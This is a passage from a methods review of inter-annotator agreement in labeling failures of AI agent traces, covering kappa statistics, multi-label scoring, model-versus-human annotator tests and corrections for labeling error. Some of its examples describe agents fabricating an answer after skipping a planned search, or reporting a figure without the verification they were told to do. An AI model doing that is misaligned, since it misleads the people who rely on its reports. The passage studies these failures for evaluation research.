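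| Question | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Were all claims grounded in information that one of the agents had? | 0.40 |
| Did either agent ask the other for a specific fact? | 0.65 |
| Did the agents combine both halves of the puzzle before the deciding claim? | 0.69 |
| Did the agent receiving the answer rework it before accepting? | 0.57 |

Annotators can check grounding without guessing what an agent was thinking, but it had the lowest agreement because they have so much to check. An annotator can answer yes to the second question after finding one request for a fact, but has to examine every claim before deciding that all of them are grounded. In one conversation about a street map, an agent listed eight walls and put six in the wrong place because it had swapped rows and columns. An annotator who didn't compare the coordinates with the map would have missed the error.

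Sun and colleagues attribute the low agreement to experts having different thresholds. However, a model annotator matched the experts' majority vote on grounding with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, well above the experts' agreement with one another. If the experts had followed several equally valid readings, the majority vote would have been somewhat arbitrary and hard for the model to match. More likely, most conversations had a right answer that individual experts often missed. A longer definition would do little to prevent those mistakes, but software that compares each stated coordinate with the map would help.

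### What the audit of TRAIL found

Madvil and colleagues checked some of TRAIL's human labels against the traces. In one trace, an agent kept calling a page-scrolling tool with malformed arguments. The TRAIL annotators assigned the error to the tool's span in steps 4 and 5 but to the model's span in steps 6 and 7, although the model had made the same mistake each time. Any model annotator that treated the four steps consistently would have been marked wrong on two of them. A one-sentence rule, such as always assigning the error to the span that produced the arguments, would fix this.

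A different trace shows two categories overlapping. The agent skipped a search it had planned and made up an answer. TRAIL labels this single act both "Goal Deviation", defined as having "deviated from the task or the subtask", and "Instruction Non-compliance", which covers doing something other than the task provided. A revision could merge the two categories, or reserve one for departures from the agent's own plan and the other for departures from the user's instructions. But this agent did both, so the second option would also need a rule on whether one act can have two labels.

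Madvil and colleagues also found a label that the trace contradicts. The agent made two web searches. The first was too specific, the tool recommended a broader one, and the second search worked. An annotator marked a search as resource abuse because the agent had supposedly repeated the same call with an empty query, but both searches had real queries. Better definitions would not have prevented this mistake, though a second annotator reading the trace from scratch would probably have disagreed with the label.

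In their audit, Madvil and colleagues give an example of each of these problems but do not count how many of TRAIL's 841 labeled errors are affected. They work at Deepchecks, a company that makes evaluation software, and faults in the human labels would help explain why their own system disagreed with some of those labels.

### What predicts agreement

Annotators tend to agree more about what happened than about why. In *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students applied a full set of definitions and rules to 50 unsafe traces. On average, their labels matched the benchmark's final labels 84.7% of the time for the source of the risk and for the resulting harm, but only 67.3% for how the agent went wrong. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), pairs of annotators with access to screenshots judged whether agents had completed computer tasks, and their kappas were between 0.77 and 0.88.

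Model annotators show a similar pattern. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that act on outdated information even though they have the current version. Two passes by a model annotator agreed with a kappa of 0.67 on whether this had happened. Kappa was close to zero when model annotators judged why it had happened, for instance whether the agent had failed to apply an update or had been swayed by a value mentioned more often. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) compares a model's labels for false or unfounded statements with a person's, and finds moderate to substantial agreement on factual errors but slight agreement on logical ones.

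Annotators can disagree even when the evidence is in the trace if they must search widely for it, as the grounding question showed. Qi and colleagues found the same in a pilot study in which three annotators went through 50 traces step by step and had to cite evidence for every error. Fleiss' kappa was 0.54 for whether a step contained an error, but only 0.38 for whether the agent later repaired the error, continued to rely on it, or never used it again. An annotator has to read the rest of the trace to establish that an agent never used a wrong number again.

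Longer traces probably lower agreement, because they require more of this reading and contain more candidates for the decisive error. The pilot traces averaged 7.6 errors each, and longer ones had more. Besides the decisive error, about two errors per trace persisted to the end, so annotators often had to choose among several unrepaired mistakes. The drop in agreement from τ²-Bench to SWE-Bench Pro does not isolate the effect of length, because the SWE-Bench Pro traces also involve much more code. Qi and colleagues report how model accuracy changes with length within a benchmark, but not how human agreement does.

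*Failure as a Process* (2026) is a possible counterexample. Its two annotators reached kappas of 0.78 to 0.94 on failed runs by coding agents, from a dataset averaging about 35 steps per run. But both reviewed the same draft labels from Claude Opus 4.6, which could partly explain their agreement.

Using fewer categories improves agreement only somewhat. When Fei and colleagues grouped 45 failure types into four root causes, their model annotator's kappa with the experts rose from 0.75 to 0.83. They also reported high agreement on the full 45 types, though possibly on traces that their experts had already discussed. In *TRAJDEBUG*, agreement was lowest for the label with the fewest options. Annotators will still disagree when two categories fit the same act, however many categories the codebook has.

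### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Rewriting a codebook and measuring agreement again cannot show whether annotators disagreed because the definitions were unclear or because several answers were valid. A rule such as "choose the earliest mistake" produces agreement in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would need evidence about what caused the failures that doesn't come from the labels.

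Researchers could start with failures they built themselves. Fan and colleagues do this for memory errors by writing each scenario as a program of events, such as a price changing or an exception expiring. Software then computes the right answer, along with the wrong answer an agent would give if, say, it relied on the value mentioned most often, so the cause of that wrong answer is known before any agent is tested.

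A labeling experiment could plant one fault in half the traces and two in the other half, where correcting either of the two would save the run. New annotators would receive either a short codebook or a refined one and list every step whose correction would have prevented the failure. On traces with one fault, any improvement in agreement from the refined codebook would show how much of the disagreement came from vague wording. Annotators who understood a run with two faults should list both, so listing only one would be a mistake.

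With 100 traces and one pair of annotators for each codebook, the standard error of the difference in raw agreement would be about 7 percentage points. A rise from 50% to 70% would be clearly distinguishable from sampling noise, but a rise of 5 points would not.

Planted faults cannot show how often real failures have several causes. To measure this, researchers could take real traces on which annotators still disagreed after using the refined codebook, and have each annotator write a specific correction. They would rerun the agent many times with each correction separately, and also with no correction, since agents sometimes succeed on a second try anyway. The share of these traces on which two different corrections each raised the success rate would show how much of the remaining disagreement came from failures with several valid explanations.

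Some annotators should also relabel the same traces several weeks later. When people contradict their own earlier labels, the likely cause is inattention or an unstable threshold, so the rate of such contradictions would show how much disagreement between annotators to expect from those causes alone.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* already supplies a runnable environment with each of its 220 failed traces, which is much of what rerunning them requires. The 24 traces that Qi and colleagues excluded would also be worth rerunning, because three trained annotators chose three different steps in each, despite having the same rules and evidence.

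## Traces that show several failures at once

Failed runs often contain more than one failure. According to counts that Cemri and colleagues published for 100 traces, o1 marked an average of 8.0 of the 14 MAST categories per trace when the ChatDev agents ran on CodeLlama, a small open model. With Qwen2.5-Coder, a stronger model, the average was 2.9. A single primary label per trace would leave out most of these failures.

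### One trace, three failures

In one invented trace, a manager asks an agent for the total refunds paid in June and tells it to check the figure against the monthly statement before answering.

1. The agent misreads the request and plans to look up July, which has just begun.
2. It searches for July refunds. The tool returns an empty list and a message that the July records are not available yet.
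3. It runs the identical search three more times, with the same result.
4. It reports that refunds were zero, without opening the monthly statement.

The misread month caused the repeated searches, because a search for June would have worked the first time. The skipped check is a separate mistake, since the agent could have opened the statement no matter what it had searched for. The skipped check also fits two MAST categories, because the agent left out a verification and disobeyed an instruction in the request.

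Suppose three annotators mark every MAST category they see and then pick a primary label.

| | Annotator A | Annotator B | Annotator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disobeyed task specification | Yes (primary) | Yes | Yes (primary) |
| Step repetition | Yes | Yes | No |
| No or incomplete verification | Yes | Yes (primary) | Yes |
| The other 11 categories | No | No | No |

Annotator A picks the earliest mistake as primary, which is the rule Qi and colleagues use to identify the decisive step. Annotator B picks the skipped check because running it would have kept the wrong answer from reaching the manager. Annotator C agrees with A about the primary label but considers the repeated searches reasonable because the records might still have been loading.

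| Pair | Yes/no decisions that match | Same set of categories | Same primary label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 14 of 14 | Yes | No |
| A and C | 13 of 14 | No | Yes |
| B and C | 13 of 14 | No | No |

Annotators A and B agree perfectly on the full set of labels but not at all on the primary label, while A and C agree on the primary label but not on the full set. Multi-label agreement falls when annotators differ about what counts as a failure, and primary-label agreement falls when they differ about which failure matters most.

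Annotators can also disagree even when their labels match. An annotator who overlooked the wrong month might still mark "disobeyed task specification" because of the skipped check, whereas A chose that label because of the month. Researchers can detect this by asking annotators to cite a step for each label.

### Scoring sets that partly overlap

Exact-set agreement treats A and C as a complete mismatch, just like two annotators with no label in common. The Jaccard index gives partial credit:

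Jaccard index = categories both annotators marked / categories at least one of them marked

A and C agreed on two of the three categories that either of them marked, so their Jaccard index is 2/3, or 0.67. A and B score 1, and B and C score 0.67.

The Jaccard index ignores categories that neither annotator marked. If the codebook had 64 categories instead of 14 and the extra 50 did not apply, A and C would match on 63 of 64 decisions (98%) instead of 13 of 14 (93%), but their Jaccard index would still be 0.67. The index does not correct for chance, so annotators who automatically marked a very common category would get credit for it without reading the trace. Researchers can correct for chance by using 1 minus the Jaccard index as the measure of disagreement in Krippendorff's alpha.

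*BenchTrace* (2026) applies the index to lists of failures instead of lists of categories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each listed the core failures in runs from six tasks, and their lists had a Jaccard index of 0.64 to 0.85. Cohen's kappa for the categories they gave to the shared failures was only 0.23 to 0.64. On the BabyAI task, the Jaccard index was 0.73 and kappa was 0.23, so the models mostly picked the same failures but classified them differently. Both models started from the same rule-based draft, which probably made their lists more alike.

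### Agreement on 536 failed runs

The three annotators for *Repair or Resample?* each found the event in a trace where the failure first became something a developer could act on, marked every category that applied there, and chose one as primary. The study's four categories are repeated or stalled progress, violation of a task constraint, an unresolved runtime problem, and inconsistency between an agent's plan, its action and the outcome. The first merges two MAST categories, step repetition and not recognizing when to stop.

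| What the annotators had to match on | Fleiss' kappa | All three agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Type of failing event | 0.81 | 91% |
| Primary category | 0.62 | 86% |
| The failing event itself | Not defined | 74% |
| Exact set of categories | 0.57 | 52% |
| Complete record (all of the above) | Not reported | 39% |

An exact match on the set is harder than agreement on a single category because annotators must agree on all four categories. Pairs of annotators agreed on 79% to 94% of decisions, depending on the category. If their disagreements had been independent across categories, they would have chosen the same set in about 57% of cases. The actual figure was 65%, so the disagreements were somewhat concentrated in the same traces. Exact matches are rarer with longer codebooks. With 14 categories and 95% agreement on each, only 49% of sets would be identical if disagreements were independent.

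The kappas for the primary category and the exact set are close, even though unanimity differs by 34 percentage points. The published figures imply chance agreement of 73% for the primary category and 17% for the set. Chance agreement of 73% would require annotators to have put about 85% of their primary labels in a single category. That is hard to reconcile with the final labels, where no category is primary in more than 38% of traces. The final record matched at least one of the three original ones in 81% of traces, so the two sets of labels should not differ that much. One of these figures may be wrong, so the small gap between the two kappas should not be given much weight.

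The fourth annotator, who adjudicated the final labels, added 123 category labels that none of the other three had chosen and removed 69 that at least one had. All three had chosen 16 of the removed labels.

Repeated or stalled progress accounted for 86 of the 123 additions and had the lowest kappa, 0.37. The agreement figures imply that the original annotators marked it in about 21% of traces on average, but it appears in 54% of the final labels. The original annotators may have overlooked it, or the adjudicator may have read the category more broadly. Nobody tested whether another adjudicator would have made the same additions.

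Under the researchers' rule for this category, behavior counts as repetition only if it continues after the trace has shown that the current plan cannot succeed. One justified retry does not count, and neither does a retry with new parameters or new evidence. In the invented trace, annotator C would now have to mark repetition, because the tool's output had already shown that the July records were unavailable. The paper reports no second round of labeling to measure how much the rule helps.

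The final labels also show how much the choice of scheme affects which failure looks most important.

| Category | Present | Primary |
|---|---|---|
| Plan, action and outcome inconsistent | 466 (87%) | 139 (26%) |
| Task constraint violated | 439 (82%) | 125 (23%) |
| Runtime problem unresolved | 289 (54%) | 203 (38%) |
| Repeated or stalled progress | 288 (54%) | 69 (13%) |

Unresolved runtime problems are the most common primary label, but inconsistency appears in far more traces. The average trace has 2.77 of the four categories, all attached to one failing event. Much of the overlap therefore comes from several categories fitting the same event, so annotators cannot remove it by locating the failure more precisely.

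Exact-set agreement can be high. In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), a study of agents that diagnose faults in cloud software, two authors gave identical sets of codes to 144 of 154 traces (93.5%). The fairest comparison is with the 65% agreement between pairs of annotators in *Repair or Resample?*. But the two authors in *Beyond Fault Localization* were recoding traces after their codebook had stabilized, so they may have remembered some of the traces. Exact matches would also be easier if most of the traces had only one code.

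### How the order of categories can decide the result

When several categories fit a trace and software takes the first match as the primary label, the order of the categories can determine which failure appears most common. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, measured this effect for language models solving mathematical word problems. The study does not involve agents, but the same arithmetic applies to any codebook with overlapping categories.

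Claude Sonnet 5 read 2,316 solutions by twelve models in eleven languages and checked each one separately for every failure category. Two of the categories overlapped heavily. In "compositional collapse", a model notices a required part of the problem and then drops or misuses it. In "reasoning drift", the early steps are correct and a later step introduces an error that spreads. A model that notes a bulk discount, prices the first items correctly and then forgets the discount fits both categories.

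Of the 1,546 wrong solutions, 50.1% had evidence for more than one category, nearly always these two. Software then checked the categories in a fixed order and assigned each solution the first one with any evidence. Ten invented failures, in roughly the same proportions, show the effect of changing the order.

| Evidence found | Failures | Label if collapse comes first | Label if drift comes first |
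|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse only | 3 | Collapse | Collapse |
| Both | 5 | Collapse | Drift |
| Drift only | 1 | Drift | Drift |
| Neither | 1 | Other | Other |

With the same evidence, collapse accounts for eight of the ten failures under one order and three under the other. In the real data, its share ranged from 26.4% to 76.4% across the six orders that could make a difference, because 26.4% of failures had evidence of collapse alone and 76.4% had any evidence of it. Swapping collapse and drift in the order changed the most common failure for eleven of the twelve models.

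Beesetty originally found that collapse was the dominant failure in every model, but later withdrew that claim. The paper instead reports the share of each model's failures that show any evidence of collapse, which ranged from 50% to 90% and doesn't depend on the order. That share still depends on Claude's labels, and people mostly failed to reproduce the collapse labels Claude gave under the original prompt. That prompt asked for evidence of every category in every solution, which may have encouraged Claude to find some. The overlap was smaller, 38.7%, among the eight models that solved at least a tenth of the problems.

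The counts from *Repair or Resample?* show how large the effect could be for agents. Its annotators chose primary labels by judgment, with no fixed priority among categories. If software had instead checked the categories in a fixed order and assigned the first one present, the primary label would have been violated constraints in 82% of traces if that category were checked first, or inconsistency in 87% if inconsistency were checked first.

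### Categories that occur together

Correlations between categories are another way to measure overlap. A correlation of 0 means two categories appear in the same traces about as often as chance predicts, and 1 means they always appear together. Cemri and colleagues found correlations of 0.17 to 0.32 between the three broad MAST groups and take this as a sign that the groups capture distinct problems.

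The highest correlation between any two of the 14 individual categories was 0.63. If two categories each appeared in 10% of traces, a correlation that high would mean that about two-thirds of the traces with one also had the other. Some MAST definitions are similar. For example, loss of conversation history includes "reverting to an antecedent conversational state", while conversation reset describes a dialogue that restarts and may lose its context. An annotator could easily apply both labels to a single event, but one problem could also cause the other, and a correlation doesn't show which of these happened.

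Low correlations are weaker evidence that categories are distinct. If annotators treat two overlapping categories as alternatives and mark only one each time, the categories will rarely appear together, even if their definitions are similar.

Two categories can also appear together in nearly every trace without being correlated. In the 100 ChatDev traces with Qwen2.5-Coder, o1 marked step repetition in 96 and failure to recognize when to stop in 94. At least 90 traces must therefore have both labels, but about 90 would be expected to have both by chance, because each label is nearly always present. Counting the traces with more than one category shows how often a primary label forces a choice, which a correlation does not show.

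### Recording both kinds of label

*Ask Your Advisor*, from October 2026, uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to give each of more than 1,600 failed runs a primary label and a full set of labels. The main comparisons use the primary labels, and the full sets show what else went wrong. In the software-engineering runs, for example, faulty verification was common with or without an advisor, and runs with an advisor also had many cases of one agent ignoring another's input.

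The human check covered only the primary label, which matched in 35 of 40 runs. The full label sets have no published agreement score, and the primary-label result cannot substitute for one, because annotators can agree on the main failure and still disagree about which others are present, as A and C did.

Labeling every failure in a trace can support estimates of how common each failure is, provided that annotators agree on each category. These labels don't show which failure mattered most, and the percentages of traces add up to more than 100%. A chain of errors also adds several labels for what may be one underlying problem. Giving each trace one primary label makes the percentages add up to 100% and lets a team assign each failed run to one repair, but it undercounts any failure that tends to occur alongside a more prominent one. Annotators also need a written rule for choosing the primary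 label, such as picking the earliest mistake or the one that is easiest to repair.

The difference matters when developers compare a system before and after a change. Suppose they stop the refund agent from misreading dates, and it no longer repeats its searches. Some runs still fail because the agent adds up the refunds incorrectly and never checks the total. If the codebook has no category for arithmetic mistakes, the skipped check becomes the primary label in those runs. Skipped checks then make up a larger share of primary labels, even though the agent skips checks no more often than before. The full sets would show the other two failures becoming rarer and no change in skipped checks.

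## Whether models match people as well as people match one another

o1's MAST labels matched the experts' with a kappa of 0.77, but that score alone does not show whether o1 could replace one of the experts. It depends on how well another expert would have matched the same labels. People overlook failures and read borderline rules differently, so even a flawless annotator would sometimes disagree with them.

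Suppose two people each get 10% of yes/no decisions wrong, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of decisions. A model with the same error rate, and errors independent of theirs, would also agree with each person 82% of the time. A model that never made a mistake would agree with each person only 90% of the time, so a researcher who required 95% agreement would reject both models.

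A model looks better when it is compared with a majority vote than with a single person. Suppose three people and a model each make independent errors on 10% of yes-or-no decisions. Any two of the people would agree 82% of the time. Their majority vote would be wrong on only about 3% of decisions, so the model would agree with it 88% of the time, even though the model is no more accurate than each person. A fair comparison scores the model and a person against the same reference.

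### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. Researchers need the model's labels and those of at least three people, usually for 50 to 100 items. Applied to failure labels, the test has five steps:

1. Leave out one person, say annotator A, and use the other people's labels as the reference.
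2. For each trace, find the share of the other people who chose the model's label and the share who chose A's.
3. Count the traces on which the model did at least as well as A, and those on which A did at least as well as the model. A tie counts for both.
4. Test whether the model's share of traces is significantly higher than A's share minus a margin.
5. Repeat with each person left out in turn, and correct for having run several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

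The margin reflects the lower cost of a model's labels. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.

Suppose the model and A tie on 80 of 100 traces, A does better on 12 and the model does better on 8. The model then does at least as well as A on 88% of traces, and A does at least as well as the model on 92%. With the margin for experts, the model has to beat 72%. Its 88% exceeds that by 16 points, or about 3.6 standard errors, so it wins against A. With the margin for crowd workers, it has to beat 82%, and it does not win because its lead of 6 points is only 1.3 standard errors.

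The basic test works badly for rare failures. Suppose all three people mark a failure in the same 6 traces out of 100, and the model never marks it. The model still ties with A on the other 94 traces, so it trails by only 6 points. That is well within the margin the test allows for experts, so the model passes without finding any of the failures. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for unbalanced labels like these.

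*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer test that this model would fail. Researchers draw three human labels for each item, replace one at random with the model's label, and compare Krippendorff's alpha before and after. They repeat this on several hundred random samples of the items. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the samples, alpha drops by less than a tenth of the disagreement among the people. If alpha among the people is 0.60, for example, it must stay above 0.56. In the rare-failure example, alpha would fall from 1 to about 0.48.

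The test also doesn't require the same people to label every item, which suits large projects that divide up the labeling. But when people barely agree, the margin becomes so wide that random labels can pass. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when alpha among people is at least 0.2.

Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard step-by-step prompt, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. The results depended heavily on the task, and none of the datasets contains agent traces. One image dataset had known right answers, so they could check the test itself. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

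Most studies of agent failures have too few people per trace for either test, but leaving out one person at a time still helps in interpreting their results.

### A model that resembles one of two people

*AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents on mathematics, science and other reasoning problems. GPT-5.6 Sol read the failed runs and marked each of 17 error categories as present or absent. Two people separately labeled 60 of those runs. Zhou and colleagues then dropped 18, mostly because the answer turned out to be correct or they could not settle whether it was. The remaining 42 runs gave 714 yes/no decisions.

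The two people agreed on 86.8% of the decisions, with a kappa of 0.47. The model agreed with them on an average of 88.0%, with a kappa of 0.54. The 95% intervals for kappa overlap (0.39 to 0.55 for the people and 0.47 to 0.60 for the model), so the model matched the people about as well as they matched each other.

That average combines two very different results, since the model agreed with one person on 84.5% of decisions and with the other on 91.5%. The published scores are precise enough to reconstruct how many errors each person marked.

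| Pair | Errors each one marked | Errors both marked | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 and person 2 | 91 and 117 | 57 | 0.47 |
| Model and person 1 | 120 and 91 | 50 | 0.38 |
| Model and person 2 | 120 and 117 | 88 | 0.69 |

The model matched person 2 much better than person 1 did, agreeing on 33 more decisions. It matched person 1 slightly worse than person 2 did, agreeing on 17 fewer.

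Person 2 and the model may both have been more accurate than person 1, or they may have shared a habit, such as counting small mistakes that person 1 let pass. A third person's labels would help distinguish between these two explanations.

Zhou and colleagues did use three people for a simpler task, labeling single steps by their function, such as planning, tool use or verification. Pairs of people agreed on 63.2% of the steps. The model agreed with individual people on 76.0%, and with the majority on 90.9%. The 76.0% is the fairer figure to compare with 63.2%, because the majority label leaves out individual slips and five of the 60 steps had no majority. By that comparison, the model still agreed with people more often than they agreed with one another. Sun and colleagues' result on grounding needs the same caution, because the model's kappa of 0.71 also measures agreement with a majority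 vote.

### Whether suggested labels inflate agreement

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* reports a larger advantage for a model. One person assigned each failure episode to one of 65 types. DeepSeek-V3.1 labeled the same episodes three times, and the majority label counted as its answer. A second person labeled a sample without seeing the earlier labels or any model output.

| Cohen's kappa for failure type | Episodes from papers | Episodes from GitHub |
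|---|---|---|
| First person and model | 0.72 (all 397) | 0.81 (all 1,196) |
| First person and second person | 0.72 (80) | 0.65 (150) |

The model and the second person did equally well on episodes from papers, but the model was 0.16 ahead on those from GitHub. The standard error of the second person's 0.65 is roughly 0.04, so sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the gap, even allowing for episodes that come from the same project.

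Models may have influenced the first person's labels. The first person saw candidate labels from keyword searches and model suggestions, while the second person saw none. If the first person tended to accept the suggestions, that would raise agreement with the model but not with the second person. The paper does not compare episodes labeled with and without suggestions, so it cannot show how much the suggestions mattered.

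Suggestions are unlikely to explain the whole result, since the model had no advantage on the episodes from papers. Zhou and colleagues also had people label another 60 steps with the model's answers visible. Agreement with the model was 67.2%, compared with 76.0% when its answers were hidden. The two sets contained different steps, so the comparison is imperfect, but it gives no sign that people simply copied the model.

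The codebook could also have favored the model. After a pilot in which kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4, the researchers rewrote the boundary rules. If the pilot compared the first person with the model, the new rules would have settled disagreements between those two, but not those of someone who joined later. To measure the effect of suggestions directly, the researchers could show them to the second person for a random half of the episodes.

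### The same model with two prompts

Beesetty shows how much a model's agreement with people can depend on its prompt. The category was again "compositional collapse" (noticing part of a problem and then dropping or misusing it). Two native speakers per language separately judged 142 wrong solutions, and the second speaker was unsure about 21. Claude Sonnet 5 had already labeled the solutions using the study's original prompt. Beesetty then gave it the same instructions the people had received, word for word.

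| Pair | Solutions | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 and person 2 | 121 | 0.66 |
| Claude, original prompt, and person 1 | 121 | 0.07 |
| Claude, original prompt, and person 2 | 121 | 0.09 |
| Claude, human instructions, and person 1 | 106 | 0.54 |
| Claude, human instructions, and person 2 | 106 | 0.64 |
| Claude with each of the two prompts | 106 | 0.20 |

If only one person had labeled the failures, the original result would have looked like proof that nobody could apply the category consistently. The second person's labels showed that people could, and Claude could too with the new prompt.

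The human instructions let Claude answer "unclear", which it did for 15 of the 121 solutions. Leaving out hard cases can raise agreement, but it explains little here, because Claude's original labels for the other 106 solutions still had a kappa of only 0.15 with person 2.

The prompts differed in four ways. The original definition covered details the model had "noticed or invented", while the people's covered only details it had noticed. The original prompt required evidence of every failure type, whereas the people answered one yes/no question. The people also had a worked example. The original prompt included an instruction for Claude to judge against the reference answer. Beesetty changed all four together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most.

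One faulty problem suggests how the reference answer could mislead. In the English version, a man's 702 puppies all have spots, and 89% of the animals are spotted. The Bengali and Chinese translations leave out the puppies' spots, so a model that solves the translated problem correctly gets 11%. With the original prompt, Claude labeled 27 of 32 such solutions as collapse, while the two people labeled 4 and 8 that way. But the faulty translations explain only part of the disagreement. Kappa between Claude's original labels and the people's was still only 0.17 when all solutions from that round of problems were excluded.

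Researchers who find low agreement between a model and a person should therefore check the prompt before they blame the model or the category. Giving the model the same definition, example and question as the people is a sensible start. Their shared interpretation may still be wrong, because both people and Claude may have followed the worked example too narrowly. The experiment covers only one category in short mathematical solutions, and the effect could be smaller or larger in long agent traces.

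Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) follow this approach in *Annotrace*, a tool for labeling the steps of agent traces. The model and the person answer questions from the same list. But the model answers first, so researchers measuring agreement would need to hide its answers from the person.

### Broad and detailed labels for debates

For *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, three people labeled each of 200 failed debates between agents, marking every category that applied. Models produced the automatic labels through a series of prompts, first summarizing each debate, then describing its failures in three to eight short tags with evidence, and finally sorting the tags into categories.

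The paper reports agreement among the human annotators as a Jaccard index and the accuracy of the automatic labels as an F1 score, and the two measures are on different scales. For two sets of labels, F1 = 2J / (1 + J), where J is the Jaccard index. This conversion is approximate for averages, but it makes the figures roughly comparable.

| | Broad categories | Detailed categories |
|---|---|---|
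| People with one another, Jaccard index | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| People with one another, converted to F1 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Automatic labels with adjudicated labels, F1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

After conversion, the scores are nearly identical. The comparison favors the automatic labels, though, because they were scored against adjudicated labels, which should contain fewer mistakes than one person's. A person scored against the adjudicated labels would probably have done somewhat better than 0.84 on the detailed categories.

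Like the Jaccard index, F1 doesn't correct for chance, which matters most for the broad categories. Recovery failures appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates and consensus failures in 83.4%. A model that marked both categories for every failed debate without reading any of them would be right about 89% of the time.

These scores apply to the whole series of prompts. A model that labels an entire debate with a single prompt might do worse, as GPT-5.4 did when given whole TRAIL traces instead of single spans.

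### Why models can agree and share an error

Some projects compare models only with other models. In a test of Annotrace, Huang and colleagues had two models answer 22 questions about six runs. The models agreed on 20, for a kappa of 0.82. One more disagreement would have lowered kappa to about 0.73. In *BenchTrace*, kappa between two models ranged from 0.23 to 0.64, depending on the task.

Low agreement between models is more informative than high agreement. When two models put the same failure in different categories, at most one of them can match a person's label. High agreement doesn't mean that either model matches people, as the test of AdaMAST's detailed categories showed.

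Suppose people mark repeated steps in 20 of 100 traces. Two models both mark those 20 and the same 30 others, in which the agent had a good reason to try again. Kappa is 1 between the models but 0.40 between each model and the people. Adding a third model that makes the same errors and taking a majority vote would produce the same labels.

Models can share a habit because they were trained on similar text or because they follow the same flawed prompt. In Beesetty's study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used the original prompt and had a kappa of 0.33 with Claude's original labels, but at most 0.09 with either person. Sharing a prompt doesn't always make models agree. Qwen2.5-32b was given the same prompt, but its kappa was 0.05 with Claude and below zero with both people. Qwen found collapse in far fewer solutions than the people did, and Claude found it in far more.

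People can also share errors, and a model that makes the same errors will look reliable in any comparison with them. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that this limit applies to every test based on human labels. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors in successful runs, as in *Who&When Pro*, and checking whether annotators find them.

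## Whether labeling errors change the conclusions drawn from many traces

Researchers usually report how often each failure occurs, or which of two agents has it more often, rather than the diagnosis of a single trace. They hope that labeling errors average out. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) sorted failed runs into seven types automatically, using fixed rules. Where the labels could be checked, they matched the majority label of three language models in 77% of cases. The paper therefore uses the labels to compare overall distributions, not to interpret individual runs.

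A total is roughly correct if the annotator wrongly adds a label about as often as it wrongly omits one. An agreement figure such as 77% doesn't show whether the two kinds of error occur about equally often.

### How errors change a reported rate

The effect of labeling errors on a failure rate depends on the annotator's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of real failures that the annotator marks. Specificity is the share of traces without the failure that the annotator leaves unmarked.

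reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The first product represents the failures found, and the second represents the false marks. The reconstructed table for o1 on MAST gives a sensitivity of 0.77 and a specificity of 0.97. With those values, 1,000 traces would produce the following on average.

| | Rare category | Common category |
|---|---|---|
| Traces with the failure | 20 (2%) | 300 (30%) |
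| Correctly marked | 15.4 | 231 |
| Wrongly marked | 29.4 | 21 |
| Reported rate | 4.5% | 25.2% |

The rare failure appears more than twice as common as it is, and about two-thirds of the traces marked with it don't contain it. The common failure's measured rate is only about a sixth below its true rate. Errors distort a rare category more because nearly every trace lacks the failure and could be falsely marked. At a true rate of about 11.5%, the misses and false marks would cancel out.

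*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) calculates the same effect for models that look for planted errors in medical agents' work. If 1% of cases contained an error, only 25% of the best model's warnings would be correct. If 5% of cases contained one, 63% of the warnings would be correct.

The reported rates would at least rank the categories correctly if sensitivity and specificity were the same for every category, but in MAST they can't all be the same. The percentages in its April 2025 version fit a total of 601 failures, which means o1 marked an agent ignoring another's input only once in roughly 200 traces. With a specificity of 0.97, it would have marked this failure about six times even if it never happened.

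Annotators can differ even more in how readily they mark a failure. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a model annotator marked unverified claims about a tenth as often as the human labels did. The human labels counted a failure if either of two people had marked it, but that could at most double an average person's count, so this rule alone doesn't explain the gap. A ranking based on the model's labels would make unverified claims look like a minor problem.

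### Reversing the formula

Someone who knows both error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the rare category, the corrected rate is (0.045 − 0.03) / 0.74, or 2%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models.

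The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. The estimate of o1's specificity comes from 2 false marks in 71 decisions, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.90 to 0.99. Over that range, the corrected rate for the rare category goes from below zero to almost 5%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of product and film recommendations, one specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four rates corrected with it were negative.

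Developers can use software such as ai-evals-course's *judgy* to correct failure rates for labeling errors. skills.sh's *Validate Evaluator*, a set of instructions for testing model annotators, recommends about 100 human-labeled traces per failure type, half with the failure and half without. It suggests revising the annotator's prompt until sensitivity and specificity both exceed 90%. That standard is too loose for rare failures. If both were exactly 90%, the annotator would report a failure in 11.6% of traces when only 2% had it, and 50 traces without the failure are too few to correct that rate precisely.

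### When comparisons between agents fail

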